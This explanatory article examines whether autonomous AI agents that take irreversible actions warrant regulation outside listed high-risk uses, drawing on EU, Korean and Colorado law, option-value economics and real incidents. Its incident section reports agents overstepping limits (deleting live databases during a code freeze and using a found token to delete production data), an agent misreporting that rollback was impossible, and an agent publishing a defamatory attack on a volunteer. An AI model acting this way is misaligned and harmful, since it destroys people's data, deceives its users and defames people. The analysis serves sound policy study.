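# AI agents and irreversible actions: should autonomy trigger regulation where no high-risk category applies?

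## What an AI agent is and how risk classes work

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions through tools, with little human involvement between steps. Companies use agents to write and deploy software, answer customers, process invoices and screen job applicants. Laws on AI mostly assign their heaviest duties by area of use, so the rules are much stricter for a system that ranks job applicants than for one that tidies a database. But an agent can do a lot of damage, some of it permanent, in an area that no law lists. Lawmakers and researchers disagree about whether such agents should face stricter rules because of how they act, regardless of the area.

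### A coding assistant at work

Suppose an online shop has given a coding assistant write access to its live database, which holds real customer and order records. Some customers have two accounts under the same email address, and an engineer gives the assistant the goal of merging them.

The assistant is built around a large language model, which by itself can only produce text. The software around the model turns it into an agent by offering it a set of tools (run a database query, edit a file, execute a script) and carrying out whichever one the model selects. The model first writes a plan to find the duplicates, write a script that merges each pair, try the script on a test copy, and run it on the live database. It then makes its first tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs, here a query that counts duplicate addresses. The software runs the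 query and adds the result, say 3,000 pairs, to the text from which the model generates its next step. The loop repeats until the model reports that the task is complete or some limit stops it, whether or not the engineer is watching.

Now suppose that the test copy is a year old and lacks the table in which the shop keeps gift-card balances. The script passes its tests. On the live database, it moves each customer's orders to one account and deletes the other. A database rule removes everything attached to a deleted account, so the gift-card balances are deleted too. No single step was extreme, but the script was run on the live database because it had passed tests on an outdated copy that nobody had checked.

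That is an action chain: a sequence of actions in which each step builds on the results of earlier ones. The assistant's autonomy is how far it acts without a person deciding or approving each step. Autonomy differs from capability. The shop could keep exactly the same model and add an approval gate, a point at which the agent must stop until a person authorises the next action, in front of every deletion. The assistant would be just as skilled and a good deal less autonomous. (Some proposals grade autonomy in levels.)

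A consequential action materially changes someone's money, property, data, safety, rights or reputation. Wiping the balances was consequential in this sense, unlike counting the duplicates. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects in time, or if undoing them takes effort or expense that is large relative to what was at stake. Whether an action is reversible depends on circumstances as much as on the command. If the shop backs up its database every hour, recovering from the deletion takes an afternoon. If the only backup is a week old, restoring it means losing a week of orders, and with no backup the balances are gone. An action can also be consequential but easy to reverse, like a payment between two accounts of the same company, or irreversible but trivial, like the deletion of an unneeded log file. The worry about agents concerns actions that are both consequential and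 irreversible.

Definitions of "agent" vary. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition in the research literature, and the leading companies emphasize different things. OpenAI's definition emphasizes that the system accomplishes tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic's emphasizes that the model directs its own process and tool use. Lassiter and Bent use degrees along five dimensions, including autonomy. A checklist is more convenient for legal purposes, and Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) provide one in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. By their definition, an agent breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls external tools, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each, changes something outside itself, and adjusts its plan to the results. The shop's assistant does all five. Still, a rule for AI agents has to specify which systems it covers,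 because the meaning of the term is not yet settled enough to do that by itself.

### Regulation by risk class

Legislators have mostly avoided the problem by regulating how AI is used. They list the uses they consider sensitive, attach duties to them, and regulate the rest lightly. This creates risk classes, which are legal categories that determine which duties apply to a system.

The EU AI Act, the best-known law of this kind, has four tiers. It bans a few practices, including harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people. High-risk systems are legal but must meet the Act's strictest requirements, including risk management, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. Systems that interact with people or generate content are subject to transparency duties, such as telling users they are dealing with a machine. All other systems count as minimal risk, and the Act itself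 adds almost no duties for them.

A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, or because its use appears in Annex III, a closed list of high-risk uses in eight areas that include employment, education and law enforcement. Whether a system falls under the list depends mainly on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, marketing and technical documents, though the full test has further steps. The provider develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it under its own authority. In the example, the provider is whoever sells the coding assistant and the deployer is the shop. Most agents also run on a general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks and be built into many systems. The Act has separate rules for the companies that provide these models.

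According to the European Commission's question-and-answer page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the transparency rules for agents started on 2 August 2026. The high-risk requirements do not start until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

According to its preamble, the Act sorts AI systems by use to keep the rules proportionate to the intensity and scope of the risk. Strict duties cost money for documentation, testing and staff, and most software with some AI in it could do little harm. It would be odd to put a photo filter through the same checks as a tool for sentencing or hiring.

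Lists are also meant to provide legal certainty. A provider can read Annex III before building a product and form a fair idea of how it will be classified. A rule that covered any system "able to cause serious damage" could apply to nearly everything with write access, and a provider might not learn that its product was covered until a court ruled on it.

The remaining reason is neutrality between technologies, which also explains why agents have no class of their own. Nannini and colleagues describe the absence of the word "agent" from the Act as a deliberate choice. The legislature defined an AI system by its functions so that it would not have to revise the definition each time the technology changed. The European Commission also says that agents are not a separate category and that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are enough to cover them, though it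 calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". The Act's definition of an AI system mentions "varying levels of autonomy", so autonomy helps to bring an agent under the Act, but it plays no direct part in determining the agent's risk tier.

Nannini and colleagues matched common kinds of agent to the rules each one triggers. Most of these agents share the same basic design, a language model that calls tools, but their risk class depends on what they are used for. An agent that screens CVs and ranks candidates is high-risk, while one that processes invoices and triggers payments is not, unless it also assesses creditworthiness. For an agent that writes code, commits it and deploys it to a staging environment, they list no high-risk trigger. They do list the transparency rules, plus the Cyber Resilience Act (the EU's law on the security of digital products) if the code goes into such a product.

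They also note that a draft European cybersecurity standard flags open-ended code execution as a risk. The standard is of limited help with agents outside the high-risk categories, because it implements a requirement that binds only high-risk systems.

An unlisted agent is still subject to other rules. Data protection law applies if it handles personal data, and the shop will have a contract with its supplier. But the part of AI law that requires someone to check an agent before it does harm does not apply.

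### South Korea and Colorado

The method has spread beyond Europe. South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. Its strict class is "high-impact" AI. According to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*, a system belongs to this class only if it may significantly affect or endanger human life, physical safety or fundamental rights, and is used in a specified sector, such as energy, healthcare, nuclear power, transport or education. The last item on the sector list, in CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, allows a presidential decree to add other areas, but these must also have a significant impact on life, safety or basic rights. A shop's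 lost records would not easily meet that test.

South Korea has so far enforced its Act lightly. When the Act came into force, Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* reported that the government would hold off fines for at least a year and investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or human rights violations. That grace period ends in January 2027, and *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”* (김, 2026) reported that the country's main employers' federation has asked the government to extend it.

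The list has not yet created much certainty. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, described confusion over what counts as high-impact AI. The article also reported a lawyer's criticism that the country lacks adequate procedures for assigning responsibility and compensating victims when an AI system acts directly and causes an accident.

In June 2026 the Korean lawmaker Kim Hyun and eleven colleagues introduced a bill that would require operators to set the scope of an agent's authority in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. In August, 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, listed it among about ten pending amendments to the AI Basic Act. The government's study group seems less inclined to add rules for agents. According to 박 (2026), in *AI기본법 '용어 정비·최소규제 유지' 가닥…에이전트는 현재 법제로*, its draft reform tidies the Act's terms, keeps regulation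 of general-purpose AI to a minimum and leaves agents under current law.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) recounts that Colorado's 2024 AI Act followed the EU's risk-graded model and regulated "high-risk" systems that were a substantial factor in "consequential decisions". The law never took effect, and on 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that moved away from the EU model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new law drops the "high-risk" label and covers automated technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision about a consumer.

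Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* ties such decisions to seven domains: education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care and essential government services. A company that uses the technology in one of these domains must give notice beforehand. After an adverse outcome, it must explain the technology's role within thirty days and, on request, offer human review where that is commercially reasonable. The bill exempts calculators, spell-checkers and firewalls by name, which helps keep it proportionate.

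Colorado's statutory definition of a consequential decision covers any "decision, determination, or action" about a consumer that affects that person's access to something in a listed domain, or its terms. An assistant that wipes thousands of gift-card balances has taken a consequential action as the term is used here, but it has not made a consequential decision under Colorado's definition, because wiping a balance does not determine whether anyone gets a loan or lease, or on what terms.

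The new law starts on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still gave that date in late November in *A view from DC*. The attorney general's detailed rules were still in draft in October, and the office had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that this gave firms nothing concrete to plan against.

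California's rules on automated decisions start the same day, and they do take autonomy into account. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, they apply only where the technology substantially replaces human decision-making. But they are also limited to five domains, all of which Colorado covers too. Outside those domains, California's rules leave an agent as free as Colorado's do, even if it acts with no human involvement.

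### More scrutiny, or high-risk by default?

The shop's coding assistant can therefore destroy the property of thousands of people even though its use is on none of these lists. People commonly give two answers to this problem, and they often argue for one with evidence that supports only the other.

On a modest view, such an agent deserves more scrutiny than its area of use would suggest. The shop could, for example, require approval before deletions or give the assistant narrower permissions. A legislator could write an action-based duty, a legal duty that depends on what a system can do, whatever sector it works in. Kim Hyun's bill is roughly of this kind, and it would not need to move any agent into a stricter class.

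The strong answer is that the law should treat such agents as high-risk by default, unless the provider shows or arranges that they are not. In the EU, this would apply all the high-risk requirements at once and put the burden of proof on the provider.

A deleted database is good evidence for the modest answer but much weaker evidence for the strong one. The strong answer also needs a reason to think that the high-risk requirements would have prevented the loss, and a definition that covers the shop's assistant but not every small script that calls a language model. Some of the requirements fit the case well, since logs would show which command did the damage and human oversight might have stopped it. Checking training data for bias would not have helped with a stale test copy. Similarly, a critic who shows that high-risk paperwork would overwhelm small developers has made a fair point against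 the strong answer but has not refuted the modest one, because the assistant still has write access.

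## Why autonomy, chained actions and irreversibility may call for more scrutiny

The argument for watching the shop's coding assistant more closely than its area of use requires has four premises:

1. How much harm an AI system can do depends on what it is able to do, as well as on where people use it.
2. The more autonomous a system is, the smaller the chance that a person catches an error before it takes effect.
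3. Errors accumulate over an action chain, and the harm may not show in any single step.
4. Nobody can correct an irreversible action afterwards, and light regulation relies on correction afterwards.

If these premises are true, an agent that can take consequential actions in this way deserves extra scrutiny even where no high-risk category applies. No single premise is enough. For example, many factory robots are highly autonomous but affect only the product they are making.

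Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) made much of this argument a few months after the release of ChatGPT, in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, which is also the source of the robot example. They treated agency as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic the less its designers specify how to reach a goal, the more directly it affects the world without human intervention, the more it behaves as if pursuing a measurable objective, and the further ahead it plans. They also argued that neither the draft EU AI Act nor British plans to regulate by sector covered agentic systems that could be "intrinsically high-risk" and be used in many sectors at once. The final Act did not close this gap for agents outside its listed uses.

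### Acting without a person in between

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) illustrates the first premise with online fraud. An agent can run a phishing campaign itself, where a chatbot can only explain how.

When a system only gives advice, its area of use is a fairly good guide to the damage it can do, because the advice has no effect until a person acts on it. The stakes are those of the person's decision, so advice about a prison sentence matters more than advice about a database. Once the system can act, the damage it can do also depends on its permissions. With read-only access, the shop's assistant would have had the same area of use but could not have deleted anything. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the EU AI Act tacitly assumes the older arrangement, in which roles are neatly divided between human actors and risks stay fairly stable after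 deployment.

The second premise is that agents are hard to supervise. Kolt compares them with human employees and contractors, whose principals (the people they act for) control them through incentives, monitoring and penalties. Pay and penalties have little effect on software. Monitoring is expensive when an agent works faster than anyone can follow, and harder still when it takes steps that no human colleague would have thought of. There is also a commercial incentive to supervise less, because an agent saves little work if a person must approve every step. AutoGPT, an early agent, asked for the user's consent to certain actions, and its developers planned for it to ask less often as the project matured.

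A human supervisor might also have missed the shop's error. The engineer would have seen a script that passed its tests and might well have approved it. So the premise is only about probabilities, and it is weaker when the supervisor knows nothing that the agent doesn't.

Kolt adds that monitoring identifies problems without preventing them. That may be enough if someone can still reverse the action. Kolt quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who worried in 1960 about machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene". Wiener concluded that people should be quite sure beforehand that they have given such a machine the right purpose.

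### How errors build up

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and each step succeeds or fails independently. Its chance of completing a task without an error is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of steps, which is about 90% for 10 steps and about 60% for 50. An agent that is right 99.9% of the time completes 50 steps without an error in about 95% of runs. But if its owner responds by giving it 500-step jobs, the figure falls back to about 61%.

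These percentages are illustrations, not measurements of any real agent, and the sum is rough for two reasons.

Errors tend to cluster in difficult or unfamiliar jobs, so they are not independent. Suppose an agent makes no errors in half of its jobs and gets 98% of steps right in the other half. Its average is still 99% per step, but about 68% of its 50-step runs will be flawless, rather than the 60% expected if errors were independent, because the errors are concentrated in fewer runs. The runs that go wrong also tend to contain more errors.

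Agents also correct some of their own mistakes. A coding agent that gets an error message will usually try something else. If an agent that is 99% reliable per step notices and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, it does as well as one that is 99.9% reliable, and the share of runs that end without an uncorrected error rises to 95%. However, an agent can repair a mistake only if it notices it in time. The shop's script passed its tests, so nothing prompted the assistant to look again, and once the balances had been deleted, it was too late to repair the mistake. Self-correction therefore probably reduces ordinary errors more than irreversible ones.

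Most errors are as minor as a badly named file, so a 60% chance of a flawless run does not mean a 40% chance of disaster. But the reliability of single steps is a poor guide to how a long job will turn out, and someone who approves an agent on that basis will be too optimistic.

The other half of the third premise is that a chain of actions can cause harm that is not visible in any single step. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment, published by Anthropic in June 2025, in which the company's model Claude ran a small office vending machine. Claude found suppliers for the drinks that employees wanted. It also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and failed to recognise that they were exploiting its prices. By the end of the month the business had lost money. A later version, with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive,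 did much better in Anthropic's offices but then lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

A person reviewing these sales one at a time might have approved most of the discounts. Requiring approval for each sale is therefore a poor remedy for this sort of loss, and a cap on total spending would probably work better.

Chan and colleagues similarly argue that low-stakes decisions can add up to outcomes that are "destructive, long-lasting, and hard to fix". Their example is a rent-setting algorithm that may have helped push up rents across the United States. The mechanism is somewhat different, because it involves many separate decisions in one market rather than a chain in which each step builds on the last. But the example still shows that looking at decisions one at a time can miss the harm.

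### What a check is worth

An irreversible loss can outweigh a high chance of success. Suppose an agent is considering an action with a 95% chance of gaining 100 and a 5% chance of permanently losing 3,000. The action's expected value, the average result if the situation came up many times, is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 3,000 = −55, so the agent should not go ahead.

Adding a check that costs 10 and catches 80% of errors reduces the share of actions that go wrong to 1%. If catching an error stops the action with no gain or loss, the expected value becomes 0.95 × 100 − 0.01 × 3,000 − 10 = 55, so the check makes the action worth taking.

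If someone could undo the error for 200, the check would no longer be worth having:

| | Error loses 3,000 for good | Someone can undo the error for 200 |
|---|---|---|
| No check | −55 | 85 |
| Check | 55 | 83 |

Both columns describe the same agent, making the same number of mistakes. The check prevents an error in 4% of cases, so its average value per case is 4% of the cost of an error. That is 120 in the irreversible case and 8 in the reversible one. At a price of 10 per case, the check saves money when an error costs more than 250.

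Real checks are worse than this one. Reviewers also block some sound actions, and blocking one in ten of them would lower the expected value of the irreversible action by another 9.5, to 45.5, which still makes it worth taking. A reviewer who approves nearly everything is a more serious problem. If the check catches less than about 43% of errors, the expected value is negative again, and it would be better not to take the action. The argument for approval gates therefore depends on how well people review what agents propose, which is an empirical question.

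The law may have a role even though a sensible shop would buy a check that is worth 120 and costs 10. One reason is that the shop may not bear the whole loss. If an error destroys 3,000 in gift-card balances but the shop expects only 200 in complaints and refunds, it will skip the check because the right-hand column of the table applies to it, even though the left-hand column is correct for everyone taken together. The shop also may not know how often the agent fails. Kolt treats this as a standard problem of delegation, in which people who take on an agent tend to know little about its abilities and limits beforehand, especially if they plan to use it for something new.

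### Option value and the precautionary principle

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) set out the general principle in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, using the example of authorities who must either preserve a redwood forest or open it to clear-cut logging, without yet knowing the costs and benefits. The authorities can preserve the forest now and log it later, but they cannot undo the logging. Preserving the forest therefore has an extra value, now called option value, because they can still act on what they learn in the meantime. Arrow and Fisher write that the benefits of an irreversible decision "should be adjusted to reflect the loss of options it entails".

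Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result with the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Planners often replace an uncertain quantity with its average and treat the average as certain. Henry proved that planners who do this make irreversible decisions more often than they should, even if they are not averse to risk.

The check in the worked example has the same kind of value. Whoever runs the agent will usually find out about an error eventually. Finding out late is tolerable if they can still undo the error. If the error is irreversible, late information is useless, and the check is valuable because it provides some of that information early enough for someone to act on it.

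In a later paper, Fisher wrote that option value requires uncertainty about costs and benefits, some prospect of reducing that uncertainty with time, and at least one alternative that cannot be reversed. The shop's situation met all three conditions, because the engineer did not know whether the test copy matched the live database, could have found out by comparing them, and had no recent backup from which to restore what the script deleted.

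*Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, warns that delaying a decision gains nothing if the missing information cannot be learned. An approval step may therefore add delay without benefit if the approver sees only the agent's own summary.

Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, considered an even less favourable case, in which only an irreversible commitment brings in new information. Something similar might be true of agents, because a company learns how an agent behaves on live systems mainly by running it there. But it can usually do so without an irreversible commitment, by starting with a small number of accounts, keeping hourly backups, or having the agent mark records for deletion a week before they are erased.

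Economists have also found cases in which irreversibility does not favour waiting. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the effect holds more widely than most people recognise but fails under some assumptions about how people trade off benefits over time. Most of the difficulties arise in decisions about how much to invest. Arrow and Fisher's result holds more reliably for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to run a deletion script.

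Environmental law has a similar idea in the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration says that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) uses option value to support a narrower rule, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, under which regulators should be willing to pay extra to keep their options open. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes this as paying a premium to "freeze the status quo" while new information comes in. An approval gate does the same on a small scale by holding an agent's action until someone has reviewed it.

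The US National Environmental Policy Act, one of Sunstein's main examples, requires federal agencies to discuss any irreversible commitment of resources before they approve a project. This requirement applies to projects as different as a road through a pristine area and a nuclear power plant.

### Sunstein's objections

Sunstein is also the source of two good objections to giving irreversibility special weight.

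Whether an act counts as irreversible depends on how one describes it. Under a narrow enough description, every act is irreversible, because time runs in one direction. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working will never get the afternoon back. Similarly, an agent can't unsend an email or unread a file, so a rule that covered every irreversible action would cover practically everything an agent does.

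Sunstein replies that people who worry about irreversibility mean changes that are for the worse, large, and very expensive or impossible to reverse. Losing a wisdom tooth, for example, is irreversible but doesn't call for a special principle. Courts similarly require harm to be both irreparable and serious before they order a temporary halt to an activity.

That reply also works for agents. It is the reason for defining an irreversible action by the cost of undoing it relative to the stakes, and for worrying only about irreversible actions that are also consequential. But this definition makes irreversibility a matter of degree, so a legislator has to choose a threshold. In the worked example, the threshold of 250 followed from the price and quality of the check. A real regulator would rarely know those numbers and would probably have to list types of action instead, such as deleting production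 data or sending money outside the company.

Sunstein adds that some losses differ in kind from a loss of money. It would be odd, for example, to describe the extinction of a species as a sum. Most of what an agent can destroy in a shop has a price, but for a family's only photographs or the sole record of a long experiment, the figure of 3,000 in the calculation would be a rather arbitrary measure of the loss.

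The other, more troublesome objection is that precautions bring irreversible losses of their own. In Sunstein's climate example, cutting the use of fossil fuels may lead to more nuclear power, with its own permanent risks, and firms cannot recover the money they invest in cleaner equipment. Some economists conclude that irreversibility is a reason to spend less on cutting emissions now. Sunstein disagrees with them about climate change but accepts that the answer depends on the size and likelihood of the losses on each side.

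With agents too, waiting for approval can cause irreversible harm. A security agent might detect an intruder at three in the morning and be able to disconnect the affected servers. If it has to wait for someone to wake up and approve this, the intruder may copy every customer record, and nobody can undo that. A less visible loss is the work agents would have done if their owners had not been waiting for permission.

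The best reply to this objection is to compare the effects of delay in each case. With climate change, the two sides disagree about which course keeps more options open, and mistakes take decades to show. A database deletion is a much clearer case, because waiting takes only an hour or so and the loss it may prevent is permanent. For the security agent, disconnecting a server is easy to reverse, while waiting does the permanent damage. The same reasoning therefore supports requiring approval for the deletion and letting the security agent act at once. The objection succeeds against a rule that treats every pause as safe, but it has much less force against a rule based on which of the available courses someone could still reverse the next day.

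### From scrutiny to a risk class

These points support the modest answer fairly directly. How much a check helps depends on the action, so it is natural to apply the remedy to the action too. The strong answer, that such agents should be high-risk by default, instead applies duties to the whole agent.

Checking only irreversible actions can be better than checking every action or none. Suppose an agent takes one irreversible action and a hundred reversible ones each week, with the same numbers as before. Without any checks, the week's expected value is 8,445. Checking only the irreversible action raises it to 8,555, while checking everything lowers it to 8,355.

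The EU's high-risk requirements apply to a system as a whole rather than to each action. Some, such as logging, cost little per action once they are in place, and the cost of the full set is disputed. But the requirements also cover the harmless majority of what the system does, and none of the four premises is about that majority.

The argument partly supports the strong answer. If deployers underestimate how often agents fail, approval gates will not fully solve the problem, because a deployer has to know where it needs them. The provider is better placed to find out, because it built the agent and may have seen it fail elsewhere. High-risk status would require the provider to document the system and manage its risks before sale. But a legislator could instead impose a narrower duty on providers, such as publishing error rates for deletions and payments, and the premises do not show that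 this would be too little.

Kolt recommends making agents loyal to wider interests than the user's, making their operation more visible, and allocating liability for the damage they do. These proposals differ considerably from creating a new risk class. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) argue in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that a single standard for agents that differ in kind will create unnecessary barriers for some and dangerous gaps in oversight for others.

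The vending machine is an example of the first problem. Claude ran the business badly, with a lot of autonomy and over a long chain of actions, so the case fits the second and third premises well. But the losses were small, and a PlayStation is replaceable. A rule about irreversible actions would have barely affected it, whereas a rule that made every autonomous agent high-risk by default would have applied in full unless someone had first argued for an exemption.

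## Agents that deleted live systems or published an attack

The online shop is invented, but real agents have done similar things. In July 2025 and April 2026, coding agents deleted companies' live databases, and in December 2025 another reportedly deleted part of a live system at Amazon. In February 2026, an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had turned down its code. All four agents were writing or maintaining software, which does not by itself make an agent high-risk in the EU.

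### Replit and the code freeze

Replit runs a platform where people build software by telling an agent what they want. Its customers in July 2025 included Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, which organises an online community and events for software entrepreneurs, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* recounts that Lemkin had spent nine days instructing the agent to build a front end, the part of an app that users see, for a database of business contacts.

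The app and its database were on Replit, and the agent could write to the live data. The only restrictions were Lemkin's instructions. He had declared a "code and action freeze" and told the agent to show him every proposed change before making it. During the freeze, the agent deleted the records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported from his posts.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, was impossible. Vanlightly reports in *Remediation* that Lemkin ran the rollback anyway and got his data back. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent's mistake delayed the recovery. Most of this account probably comes from Lemkin's own posts, but the guide is separate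 evidence that the feature existed.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered a refund, according to SFist (2025). He also announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones and improve its rollback feature.

The reason for the deletion is less clear. In Lemkin's screenshots, the agent wrote that it had "panicked". A language model generates this kind of explanation afterwards, when asked, so the explanation is poor evidence of what caused the deletion.

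### Amazon's Kiro

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system, according to four people who spoke to the *Financial Times*. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the setup on which the system ran, according to The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's report. The system was then down for 13 hours.

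Employees said AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them that person's permissions, according to *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Such changes normally required a second person's approval, but the engineers did not need it here.

None of the accounts mentions lost data. Customers lost only the use of the service until it came back. Amazon identifies the service as Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending on AWS, and says that the disruption affected one of 39 regions and that no customer contacted the company about it.

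Amazon rejects the newspaper's explanation and attributes the disruption to user error, specifically a role with misconfigured access. It says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Gizmodo reported that Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence".

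Both accounts describe an engineer with too much access, an AI tool and a service that went down. They differ mainly over whether to blame the access or the tool. Amazon's statement does not address whether Kiro deleted the environment, which is the most important question for judging the agent. Both sides may also have motives for their versions, since Amazon sells Kiro and Gizmodo reports that many Amazon engineers would have preferred a competitor's tools.

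Employees also described an outage involving Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools. Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false".

A similar dispute followed in March 2026 over outages on Amazon's shopping site. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal document had cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before the meeting about them. Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools and that the tools did not cause it.

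### PocketOS and the missing backups

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Crane, wrote in a post that an AI agent destroyed the company's production data on Friday 24 April 2026 (*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The company was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. The agent had a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing.

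This task did not require access to live data, but the agent could get it using an API token it found in an unrelated file. An API token works as a password for software. Crane had created this one to add and remove web domains, but it also gave full control of the company's account at Railway, which hosted the company's database. Crane says nothing had warned him of this.

When the agent found that login credentials didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume that held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's interface did not ask for confirmation. Afterwards the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It also quoted a rule against running destructive commands unless the user requested them. As quoted, the rule covered only commands in git, which tracks changes to code, so it arguably did not apply to deleting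 a storage volume.

Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they seemed to be gone too. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

On 27 April, Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). According to Railway's own account (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*), the company keeps separate off-site backups for disasters, and the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. The widely shared claim that the agent had destroyed the backups was therefore wrong, although Crane had good reason to believe it, because more than 30 hours after the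 deletion Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible.

The deletion still meets part of the definition of an irreversible action, because nobody could undo its effects in time for the people at the rental desks on Saturday.

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane says every Railway token had full powers and users had spent years asking for narrower ones. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

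### The OpenClaw agent's attack

OpenClaw is free software that lets people run an agent on their own computer. Early in 2026, an anonymous operator used it to set up an agent called MJ Rathbun. The operator told the agent to find and fix bugs in open-source scientific software and asked it to blog about its work.

The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine, away from the operator's personal data. It had its own website and an account on GitHub, where programmers share code. The operator supervised it with replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its work, the operator usually told it to respond without asking first.

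In February the agent proposed a speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected it. The project requires a person who understands the code to vouch for each contribution, and it had reserved this task for beginners. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a post of about 1,100 words. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the post accused him by name of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy, and presented invented details as facts. The agent linked to the post in its reply to the rejection, according to Willison (2026).

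The post harmed Shambaugh's reputation. He told WTOP's *Are you ready for AI to defame you online?* that it was on the first page of Google results for his name a day later. About a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, generally from people who had followed a link straight to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him, and later withdrew the article.

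Shambaugh undid some of the damage, mostly through his own work. The agent published an apology but left the attack online. Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a reply, which he thinks has worked "for now". He says he was unusually well prepared, because he recognised the author as an AI agent and had already removed his personal information from data brokers' files.

It is still unclear whether the agent acted alone. The operator, who came forward six days after the attack, denies ordering it or reading it beforehand. One clause of the operator's statement reads "I did tell it what to say", but a "not" is presumably missing. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person pretended to be an agent.

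The victim estimated these odds himself, but he gives evidence for them. The attack appeared eight hours into 59 hours of activity that continued day and night. The agent's personality file contained instructions to have strong opinions and not back down, but none to attack anyone. However, nobody can verify the operator's story, and the only activity records are from GitHub.

### Where reversibility comes from

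Railway's deletion command allows an almost controlled comparison of the same action with and without a chance to undo it. Until that week, customers who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but deletions through the programming interface took effect at once and were permanent. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface. If the same agent sent the same command today, Crane could undo it, even though the agent's behaviour would be no better.

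Whether an action can be undone depends largely on the surrounding system, as it did with the shop's backups. This is a problem for a rule that lists types of irreversible action, such as deleting live data, because it would treat a deletion with a 48-hour delay the same as an immediate one. A legislator could exempt deletions that someone can still undo, which would also give companies a reason to build in the delay.

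Such a rule might also have to cover companies that neither provide nor deploy the agent. Cursor supplied the agent that PocketOS used, but Railway controlled whether the deletion was final. Replit supplied both the agent and the database, so a duty on the provider would have reached the company that could fix the problem.

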